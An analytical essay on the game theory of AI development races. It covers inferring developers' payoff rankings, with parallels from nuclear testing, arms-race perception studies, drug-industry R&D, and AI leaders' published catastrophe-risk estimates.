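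Suppose a quarter of all pairs adopt. Then v² is at least 0.25, so v could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If v is 0.5, every pair that could adopt together did. If v is 0.9, 81% of pairs could have adopted together, but most of them didn't. The same data therefore fit both a modest benefit that firms always secure and a large one that they usually fail to secure.

Kline and Tamer (2010), in *Bounds for Best Response Functions in Binary Games*, study how a firm would respond if a regulator fixed its rival's choice, which is closer to the question about AI companies. They show that if firms may randomise and the data contain every combination of choices, observed entry decisions put no limits on the answer, even if we assume the firms are in equilibrium. Assuming instead that a firm earns at least as much alone in a market as it does with a competitor narrows the answer. A firm that entered 60%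 of markets would then have entered between none and 60% of them if its rival were certain to enter, and between 60% and all of them if its rival were certain to stay out. These ranges are wide, and estimating them requires data from many markets.

de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, found a way to learn the sign of δ while assuming very little about payoffs or about how players pick an equilibrium. In their model each player knows something private about its own payoffs, and one player's private information carries no news about another's once we take publicly known circumstances into account. Within any single equilibrium, the players' actions are then uncorrelated. But if different equilibria occur in different games, a correlation appears in the pooled data, and it has the same sign as δ.

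Take two players who each choose "advance" with probability 0.8 in half of all games and 0.2 in the other half. Both advance in 64% of games in the first group and 4% in the second, or 34% overall. If their actions were unrelated, both would advance in only 25% of games, since each advances half the time. The excess shows that each gains more from advancing when the other does. If instead one player's probability were 0.8 whenever the other's was 0.2, both would advance in 16% of games, which would show that each gains less from advancing when the other does (δ is negative). De Paula and Tang applied the method to the timing of commercial breaks on American radio and confirmed an earlier finding that stations' incentives to air commercials at the same time are stronger during rush hour and in smaller markets.

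The method needs many independent games, and there is only one AI race, with a handful of serious competitors. The assumption about private information would probably fail as well. Frontier developers buy similar chips, read the same research and depend on the mood of the same investors. If two of them speed up in the same month, they may both be reacting to a new chip rather than to each other.

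One idea from this literature that does carry over to a small number of companies is to look for something that changes one player's payoffs but not the other's. In a study of airlines that de Paula describes, Ciliberto and Tamer found that distance strongly discouraged Southwest from serving a route but slightly encouraged the traditional carriers. On a very long route, a traditional carrier can be almost sure that Southwest will stay away, so its own decision is close to one made without a rival to consider.

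The equivalent for AI would be a lawsuit, a power shortage or a funding crisis that stopped one developer and did not otherwise affect its rivals. If the rivals expected the stoppage to last, their response would be direct evidence about the sign of *a*. A voluntary pause is weaker evidence, because whatever alarmed the company that paused may also alarm its rivals, and they might slow down for that reason rather than in response to the pause.

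### The same firms, racing or pacing

Even a researcher who knew the payoffs exactly might be unable to predict whether developers would race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximising firms would keep AI development at a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk, called the hazard, can increase with the firm's distance above the threshold. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

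A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Racing instead of pacing therefore adds (1 − g)α to the growth of a firm's profits. If the rival races too, that gain falls by (1 − g)β, to (1 − g)(α − β). These two gains are the boundaries between three regions. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly growing, risk.

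- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The dividing lines are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle region. From a tie at the threshold, permanent joint pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and a permanent joint race is worth 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. But a firm cannot bring about joint pacing by slowing down on its own. Against a rival that never slows down, a firm with a small lead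 would earn 0.3396 by pacing until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Pacing would give up its lead for only a short period of safety and earn it about 1.5% less. If the rival would join it in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety and be worthwhile.

The payoffs need not be those of a stag hunt, although this looks like one. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and each firm must fix its pace permanently. Profits that grow at rate n are then worth 1/(3 + hazard − n) per unit of current profit. If only one firm races, its profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while its rival's grow at 1 − 1 = 0. The rival still faces the hazard because the racing firm is above the threshold. Profits grow at 1 if both firms race, and at 0.5 with no hazard if both pace.

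| Hazard | T | R | P | S | If firms choose once | If firms can respond to each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.222 | Stag hunt | Pacing |

With a hazard of 0.9, each firm would like to race while the other paces. But if each can watch the other, this advantage will not last, because the other will start racing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if, and only if, both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. Two companies that paced for years could therefore still have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and be held back only by fear of retaliation. Their conduct would be evidence that R (the payoff when both pace) exceeds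 P (the payoff when both race), but it would not show that R exceeds T (the payoff from racing while the other paces). Repeated choices can provide evidence about R and P that a single choice cannot, because over time each firm's restraint affects whether the other shows restraint.

With a hazard of 1.5, a stag hunt no longer has a racing equilibrium if firms can respond. A firm in the lead can slow down briefly, avoid the danger for a while and then resume, which gives up much less than committing to fall behind forever.

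But companies cannot fully watch each other, because they develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. At deployment, the capability becomes visible and begins to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly stops pacing can therefore race for a period L before its rival finds out, and it keeps the lead it has built. In the low region the firms cannot pace, however short the lag, and in the high region they can pace with any lag. In the middle region, if the hazard stays below (1 − g)α, they can pace only up to a certain lag. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 0.9, that limit is about 0.61 units of the model's time, which has no calendar meaning because the parameters are only illustrative. At a lag of 0.3, cheating is worth 0.382 and pacing 0.400. At a lag of 1, cheating is worth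 0.410.

A company might therefore refuse to slow down while its rivals' internal models were hidden, but agree once outsiders could inspect them, even though its preferences had not changed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. If a company still refused once such monitoring was in place everywhere, its refusal would be stronger evidence about its payoffs than a refusal today.

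Even firms that follow the pacing strategy keep racing if capabilities are already too far above the threshold, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the existing danger until safety caught up. Companies with the same preferences could therefore race or pause depending on when they first considered slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities.

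The model has only two firms, and safety progresses at the same rate whether they race or pause. A third developer that ignored the arrangement could make pacing much less attractive, while a pause that gave safety researchers more time would make it more attractive. We should not apply the model's numbers to actual companies. The more durable point is that a race can be one of two possible results of the same preferences. In that case, observing a race cannot tell us which result the companies would prefer.

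### Whose preferences a company reveals

Fudenberg and Koh treat a firm as a single player that cares about profit, so a disaster matters to it only because the profits stop. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered society's losses. Whether a company does so depends on who decides. The chief executive may fear a catastrophe, the board may have legal duties, investors may want a return, and the staff may be able to leave for a competitor.

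A company's actions may not match the preferences of anyone in it. Imagine a company whose founder, staff and investors have equal votes on each of the three comparisons. The founder would stop if the rival did. The staff want to win but would rather drop out than join a close race. The investors want speed regardless.

| Question | Founder (stag hunt) | Staff (chicken) | Investors (deadlock) | Majority |
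|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance if the rival restrained? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advance if the rival advanced? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer joint restraint to a joint race? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The majority's answers match the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, although nobody in the company has those preferences. Real companies reach decisions by bargaining among people who disagree, rather than by holding such votes, and the balance of influence can shift. Investors may have more say when the company needs money, and researchers may have more when competitors are trying to hire them. The same company could therefore react differently to two identical moves by a rival.

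The available options also differ from person to person. A chief executive who believes the board would appoint a replacement within a week cannot choose to pause and stay in charge. Continuing to race may then reveal only that the executive would rather run a racing company than watch someone else run it. That is a preference for P over something worse than S, since the company would keep racing and the executive would have lost influence over it. To infer more, an observer would have to know which choices the executive could have made and kept to.

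Evidence about one group within a company is weak evidence about another. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* showed that many people at these companies want governments to make a collective slowdown possible, but not that their boards would vote for one. An essay by a chief executive has the same limitation. A pause that costs the company money is more informative, because investors, the board and staff must all accept it, or at least fail to stop it.

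### Racing when racing does not pay

Choices reflect the payoffs that people believe they face. Suppose a developer's true payoffs are those of a stag hunt, with R at 4 and T at 3, but its leaders overestimate the rewards of being the only company left in the race and put T at 5. They will act like players in a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who correctly infers their ranking from their conduct has learned what they believe about the payoffs, but may still be wrong about the true ones. Penalties could change the leaders' behavior, but so could evidence that they have overestimated the prize. The second approach would not work on a developer whose estimate was right.

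Katja Grace makes this distinction in *ai as a trojan horse race*. She imagines chess champions playing aggressive chess in a competition where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the incentives are not those of a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. Companies racing to build AI could be making the same mistake, even judged only by their own interests.

Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify moving fast, even if this leaves everyone else much worse off. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, assuming that the other competitors have too much to gain from winning ever to stop. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race, and the fact that people are racing is not enough to show that.

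The image in her title is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies drag in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull in their horses is a poor reason for a city to pull in the biggest one it can find.

The comparison fits AI less well because an AI catastrophe could reach companies that had stopped building, whereas a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from whatever is in it. If the soldiers in one horse would go on to sack every city, refusing its own horse protects a city much less, and Tan's argument for ranking P above S applies again. But the same danger gives every city a reason to want all the others to leave their horses outside.

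Developers can be wrong about each other as well as about the technology, and mistakes about rivals are harder to correct. Two developers in a stag hunt who each put the chance of the other's restraint at 0.3 will both race. Each then takes the other's racing as confirmation and trusts the other less. Because neither has stopped, neither learns how the other would have responded to a credible stop.

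## How the question was put to nuclear arms and drug research

The psychologist Scott Plous thought the United States and the Soviet Union had made this kind of mistake about each other. Game theorists had often modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that each superpower would most like to be the only one arming. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous tested that assumption by surveying the US Senate. He asked respondents about all four outcomes, for their own side and for the adversary. He also used a surrogate group for Soviet political elites and reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians.

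### Asking the politicians

Plous concluded that the arms race might be better described as a "perceptual dilemma" than as a prisoner's dilemma, with both superpowers wanting mutual disarmament most but each believing that the other would most like to arm alone. The table shows an example in which each side has the payoffs of a stag hunt but believes the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for a superpower | Its actual payoff | Its payoff as the rival imagines it |
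|---|---|---|
| It arms alone (T) | 3 | 4 |
| Both disarm (R) | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm (P) | 2 | 2 |
| It disarms alone (S) | 1 | 1 |

American leaders with these payoffs would disarm if they expected the Soviet Union to do the same. But they think it will arm whatever they do, so they arm too. Soviet leaders reason the same way, so each side gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had disarmed.

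Correcting one side's mistake would not end the race. Suppose American leaders learn what Soviet leaders really want. The Soviet leaders still expect the United States to arm, so they arm, and American leaders who understand this will arm too. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is a failure to observe accurately what the adversary does, and misunderstanding concerns beliefs about the adversary's beliefs.

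Mild doubts can together lead a side to arm. Suppose each side sees a 60% chance that the other prefers joint disarmament, and an 80% chance that a rival with that preference would trust it enough to disarm. Each then puts the chance that the other will disarm at 48%. With the payoffs in the table, disarming is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%, so each side arms even though it thinks the other probably prefers joint disarmament.

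Politicians may flatter their own side when asked what each country wants. Players in a real prisoner's dilemma who wanted to look peaceful would also say that they hoped for mutual disarmament and that the enemy wanted the upper hand. Public declarations have the same weakness, since governments write them partly as propaganda. Senators also did not command the American arsenal, and a surrogate for a Soviet official could only estimate what the official thought. If each side says that it wants joint disarmament and that the other wants an advantage, one of the two descriptions of each country must be wrong, but a survey cannot show which.

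Behaviour might show which game a player is in, because players in the two games should respond differently when a rival starts to disarm. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) tested this in an experiment where people played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. When Plous used a strategy of keeping to the status quo, players in both games stayed competitive in their behaviour, attitudes and emotions. When he used a strategy of disarmament initiatives, players in the perceptual dilemma cooperated significantly more than those in the prisoner's dilemma. Plous chose the payoffs himself, so the experiment could not show which of the two games the superpowers were in.

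### Working backwards from crises

Historians can read what officials wrote in private, when they had less reason to posture. Snyder and Diesing (1977), in *Conflict among nations*, compared game theory and other theories of bargaining with the historical record of international crises. According to *The Deterrence Project*, the archive of their research, they wrote up thirteen crises in depth, studied three more without fully developing the case studies, including the 1940–41 crisis between the United States and Japan, and examined another two less intensively.

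For each crisis, Snyder and Diesing tried to work out how each government ranked four results: getting its way, compromising, giving in, and a breakdown that could mean war. The two rankings together made up the game. No single game fitted every crisis, and besides prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and deadlock, they described games in which the two governments had different kinds of preferences. In Bully, a government that would rather fight than compromise faces one that would rather give in than fight. Their example was the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France had rival claims on the upper Nile and France withdrew. In Called Bluff, the tougher government would rather compromise than fight, but would rather fight than give in.

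This method is vulnerable to hindsight. After a government backs down, it looks as if it had always preferred backing down to fighting. But a historian who infers a government's preferences from the outcome can't then use them to explain that outcome. Historians can avoid this by relying on documents written before the decision, although officials write even secret memoranda to win arguments with colleagues. Crises are also an unusual sample of disputes, because two governments that wanted a compromise, and knew this about each other, would often have settled before a crisis began.

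Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, developed a statistical method for inferring states' payoffs from how crises end. In the usual version of the crisis game, one state decides whether to challenge another. If it does, the target concedes or resists, and if the target resists, the challenger either fights or backs down. Each state knows things about its own payoffs that the other does not, so challenging or resisting gives the other side some information about them.

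The endings alone are not enough to identify the payoffs, because there are more unknowns than independent numbers in the data. The four possible endings are no challenge, a concession, a challenger that backs down, and war. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. The challenger's decisions depend on its payoffs from all four endings, and the target's decisions depend on its payoffs from the last three. Only differences between payoffs affect a choice, which removes one unknown for each state and leaves five, even if the analyst already knows how much the private part of the payoffs varies from case to case.

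The target's value for the status quo is missing from that count because no amount of data on this game could reveal it. Only the challenger decides whether the status quo continues, so the target's actions don't depend on how much it values the status quo. A developer's ranking of R and P is hard to observe for a similar reason.

Lewis and Schultz acknowledged that an analyst has to add a number of restrictions to pin down the payoffs and what influences them. One might assume, for example, that military strength changes a state's payoff from war but not from a concession. Wars and concessions would then respond differently to changes in strength, giving the analyst more information for estimating the payoffs. But the estimates would be only as good as that assumption, which may not be testable with data from the crises.

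Later papers found further problems. Wand's *Comparing Models of Strategic Choice* used the same game to illustrate how much comparing rival models depends on what the analyst assumes about the mix of player types. Lewis and Schultz had said that their model always has exactly one equilibrium, but Jo's *Nonuniqueness of the Equilibrium in Lewis and Schultz's Model* showed that it can have several. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Estimating signaling games in international relations* found that the usual techniques often failed to recover the payoffs of the standard crisis game however large the sample was, even when the game that produced the data had a single equilibrium. The paper proposed three estimators that perform better, so part of the difficulty was technical, but analysts who use them must still make assumptions about payoffs that no choice reveals.

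### When one superpower stopped testing

Something close to Plous's experiment also happened in real life. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, invited the United States to join the moratorium and extended it several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

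At first sight, this is direct evidence about T and R. The United States kept testing after its rival had stopped, as a player would in a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or deadlock, but not in a stag hunt. The Reagan administration's main explanation was that the country had to test for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons. This fits deadlock best, because it suggests that the administration preferred both sides testing to neither side testing.

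But the administration also gave reasons that a distrustful stag hunter might give. It said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests and so gave up little by pausing, and it doubted that anyone could verify a ban properly. There was also a precedent for worrying, since both superpowers had stopped testing in 1958 and the Soviet Union had abruptly resumed in 1961.

In the summer of 1986, scientists working with a private American organisation set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. This made the Soviet pause in testing easier to verify, but the United States still did not join it, which is some evidence that fear of secret testing was not the only obstacle. However, seismic monitoring cannot show whether a government will still be refraining from tests next year. A country with stag hunt payoffs that believed the Soviet Union had stopped, but expected it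 to resume at a convenient moment, could reasonably have kept testing.

Testing was also only one part of the military rivalry. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe. An American leader could have wanted both sides to disarm in nuclear and conventional weapons alike and still refused a halt that covered only nuclear weapons. For such a leader, a joint test ban would not have been the outcome labelled R in the larger game.

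Soviet conduct is no easier to interpret. The Soviet Union stopped testing for about eighteen months while the United States continued, which suggests that it ranked S above P, but its later return to testing suggests the opposite. A stag hunter might behave like this if it hoped to persuade the other side to stop and then gave up. So might a government that wanted to embarrass Washington in front of its allies, or one whose weapons programme would lose little from a pause.

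The Soviet Union announced another moratorium in October 1991, and Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union broke up. This time the United States stopped too. Congress passed a moratorium in 1992, and the last American test of the century took place that September. American preferences had probably changed since 1985, so this isn't good evidence for a stag hunt in which trust had finally risen far enough. The end of the Cold War made new warheads less valuable and Moscow's restraint more believable, and either could explain the change in behaviour.

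### Whether drug companies race

Drug companies resemble AI developers more closely than superpowers do, because they put their own money into research and hope to get there first. Economists have often imagined them racing for a patent, with each company forced to speed up whenever a competitor does. In extreme versions of the theory, the extra spending uses up all the profit from the discovery. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this idea with confidential data on individual research programmes at ten companies over more than 17 years. Cockburn also describes the study in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection on the economics of the drug industry. The sample consisted of five American and five European manufacturers, which together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

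Cockburn compares the simplest kind of race to the Klondike gold rush. News of gold brings everyone to the Yukon at once, and every nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research works this way, we would expect companies to raise their spending on a type of drug at the same time, and each company to get less out of its research when its competitors do well.

Drug companies might raise their spending together without racing. When a university laboratory discovers a new enzyme pathway, each company would have a reason to invest in drugs that act on it even if it had no competitors. This common-cause problem can make companies look as though they are reacting to each other when they are responding to the same outside event.

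Shared breakthroughs can make two companies' spending strongly correlated even if each ignores the other. Suppose each company spends 100 on average in an ordinary year and 120 in a year with a breakthrough, and half of all years have one. Each company's spending also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 5. Breakthroughs then contribute 100 to the variance of each company's spending, and the independent variation contributes 25, so the correlation between the two companies' spending is 100/125, or 0.8. Among breakthrough years alone, the correlation is zero.

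Cockburn and Henderson therefore needed a measure of scientific opportunity. They tried several, and Cockburn thought perhaps the most successful was to look up the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and note their subjects. They treated the publication of such a paper as an event that might prompt companies to invest in its subject.

They found that spending was only very weakly correlated across companies, and the correlation did not persist once they included measures of scientific opportunity. Year-to-year changes in spending were not correlated. The best predictor by far of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. Its sales of that class of drug had a small effect.

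The other Klondike prediction, that competitors' success would reduce a company's own, fit the data less well. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, in important patents per research dollar, was itself about 2% more productive. This relationship held after Cockburn and Henderson controlled for technological shocks, which could help every company in a promising field, and for many other factors. They concluded that companies learned from one another's discoveries. In the two-by-two game, such learning raises S, because a company that holds back still gets some benefit from its rivals' work.

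None of this proves that drug companies ignore each other, and Cockburn and Henderson did not claim it did. Theories of strategic competition can predict many patterns. Cockburn gives the example of a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast opponent. The leader only has to look back and speed up whenever the other does, so the runner behind may as well give up. Companies in that position would be responding to their rivals, but their spending would not rise together.

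The simple prisoner's dilemma does not predict that companies will match each other's moves either, because its players advance whatever their rivals do. Ten companies that all spent as much as they could every year would show no reaction to each other and might still regret the race. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies don't match each other's moves than that they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

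Controlling for the effect of famous papers may also remove too much. If a famous paper prompts racing companies to speed up, controlling for it removes that part of the race along with the ordinary response to good science. Slow-changing budgets could also hide a reaction, since companies seldom open or close research programmes and might take years to respond to a rival. Finally, the data covered only drug discovery, and competition may work differently in clinical development.

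### What a study of AI developers would need

A survey of AI developers modelled on Plous's would ask each company's leaders to rank all four outcomes, including the one in which their rivals stop and they carry on. It would then ask them to rank the same outcomes as they think each rival would. Leaders have a reason to give answers that make them look good, so anonymous answers from people who have sat in on the decisions would be a useful check.

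The survey would have to measure expectations separately from preferences. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, did this in a laboratory version of the crisis game. They asked players what type of opponent they thought they faced and paid them by a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so players expect to earn more by reporting their true beliefs. A researcher is unlikely to pay chief executives this way, but could still ask them for probabilities and check their forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a rival will delay its next model. The test moratorium is a reason to ask how long they expect a rival's pause to last, as well as whether they believe in it,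 and to ask while the pause is still going on.

To use companies' conduct as evidence, such as the timing of model releases, a researcher would need something like Cockburn and Henderson's list of papers. The researcher's list would record the new chips, published methods and changes in investor sentiment that reached several developers at once. Drawing it up before looking at what the companies did would make it harder to explain away a real reaction or to find one that was never there.

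## What leaders' risk estimates imply

Leaders of AI companies have seldom ranked all four outcomes publicly, but several have estimated the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. These estimates are mainly useful for comparing T and R. A developer may rank R above T if the chance of catastrophe is high enough, and that threshold depends on what the developer hopes to gain and could lose.

### From a probability to a game

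Suppose two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, each gets 0. If both do, each is equally likely to finish first. The first system is unsafe with probability p, in which case both developers get D, a large negative number. If it is safe, its developer gets W and the other gets L, which may be negative. Only the first system affects the payoffs, so the other developer can't cause a catastrophe later by building an unsafe one.

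| Outcome for the developer | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It builds alone (T) | (1 − p)W + pD |
| Neither builds (R) | 0 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |
| It stands aside while its rival builds (S) | (1 − p)L + pD |

P is always greater than S here because the catastrophe term is the same in both, as in Tan's model, and a half chance of winning is better than certain defeat.

T is greater than R only if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. That gives a threshold for the risk:

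p < W/(W + |D|)

The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The loser's payoff, L, does not appear in this condition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said that America can't pause because China won't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In this model, that is a claim about L, so it gives the US a reason to race if China is racing, but not to keep building if China has really stopped.

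Joint restraint is better than a joint race (R > P) if p > M/(M + |D|), where M = (W + L)/2 is the average payoff from a race that ends safely. If losing is at least as bad as winning is good, M is zero or negative, so any risk makes joint restraint better and rules out deadlock.

If W = 10, L = −2 and D = −100, then M is 4 and the two thresholds are 4/104 (about 3.8%) and 10/110 (about 9.1%).

| Risk of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
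|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 0 | 1.9 | −4.0 | Deadlock |
| 6% | 3.4 | 0 | −2.2 | −7.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −6.5 | 0 | −11.6 | −16.7 | Stag hunt |

By the belief formula given earlier, a developer that puts the risk at 15% will race unless it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will show restraint. That minimum is 84% if it puts the risk at 10% and 20% if it puts the risk at 25%. If losing the race is worse, with L at −20 instead of −2, the 9.1% threshold doesn't change, but the minimum for a developer that puts the risk at 15% rises from 44% to 66%.

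Chicken cannot arise in this version, because dropping out doesn't make the race safer. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 5% risk and two create a 15% risk. The payoffs are then T = 4.5, R = 0, S = −6.9 and P = −11.6, which makes the game chicken. If the risk from one racer stays at 5%, the game becomes chicken once the risk from two racers exceeds about 10.5%.

If the risk from one racer is high enough and a second racer adds to it, each developer should stop racing, whether or not the other does. For example, if each developer's system has an independent 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, a race between the two carries a risk of about 23%. T is then −3.2, S is −13.8 and P is −19.5, which is the payoff structure Oye calls harmony.

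### What leaders, staff and researchers have said

People in the industry call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Dario Amodei dislikes the term, but when an interviewer asked for his in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his range as 10% to 25%.

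Elon Musk said in October 2024 that there could be a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". He was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company at the time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). When The Economist asked him about the figure in July 2026, he neither repeated nor withdrew it, but said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

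Other leaders avoid numbers. Sam Altman has said the risk is not zero, and Demis Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

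Staff have been more specific. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which, if true, means the people with the most say over whether to race are also the most worried.

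Two more estimates came that autumn. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*). Nikola Jurkovic of METR wrote that without a substantial slowdown, AI is about as likely as not to destroy or disempower humanity before the end of 2030 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*).

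The last column of the table gives a break-even ratio, (1 − p)/p, where p is the estimated probability of catastrophe. Someone with that estimate would build alone only if catastrophe were less than (1 − p)/p times as bad as winning is good.

| Source of estimate | Date | Chance | Of what | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers (typical answer) | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | 19 |
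| Musk | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | 9 to 4 |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 3 |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Under 9 |
| Turner | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity within a decade | 2 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | About 50% | AI destroys or disempowers humanity by the end of 2030, without a slowdown | 1 |

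With the payoffs in the worked example, every individual in the table has a risk estimate above the 9.1% threshold and would be in a stag hunt. The typical surveyed researcher would be in a prisoner's dilemma. An estimate of "not zero" could fit any of these games.

The survey figure comes from a poll of machine learning researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran before ChatGPT came out. Nolan notes that the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. That change of question was enough to move the typical answer across the threshold. Yet losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so a person answering consistently could not think it more likely than all the ways combined.

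Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess." Other experts' estimates differ enormously. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The expected payoff is the same whether someone is sure the risk is 10% or thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. But a person who says 10% to mean "I have no idea" may not have thought about which bets they would accept at those odds.

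### Which danger the figures measure

The p in the payoff for building alone is the chance of catastrophe if one developer keeps building while its rivals stop. Almost nobody has given a number for that, and the published estimates cover everything that all developers might do, often over a decade or with no time limit. Jurkovic's figure is explicitly for a world that does not slow down, and Turner said the outcome "depends on what we do next". Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, but City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that help build their successors.

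A developer without rivals could spend more time on safety, so someone who puts the risk from a race at 25% might put the risk from building alone at 5%. In the worked example, building alone yields a loss of 17.5 if the risk is 25% and a gain of 4.5 if it is 5%.

Some of the risk may also remain if the developer and its main rival both stop, because others could still build the technology. Suppose a leader expects a 25% risk if either company builds and a 20% risk from third parties if neither does, and gets nothing if a third party succeeds safely. R is then −20 instead of 0, T is −17.5, P is −22 and S is −26.5. The developer is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though its leader's risk estimate is far above the threshold. Building would add only 5 percentage points to the risk, and the developer would accept up to 7.5 for the prize. If the risk from third parties were only 15%, R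 would be −15 and the game would be a stag hunt.

Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" could include disasters that don't kill everyone. If it consisted of a 5% chance of extinction, worth −100, and a 20% chance of lesser disasters, worth −10, the expected loss would be 7. The expected gain from building alone would be 7.5, so building alone would still be slightly better than joint restraint. Hubinger's lower figure is more informative here because it is specifically about human extinction.

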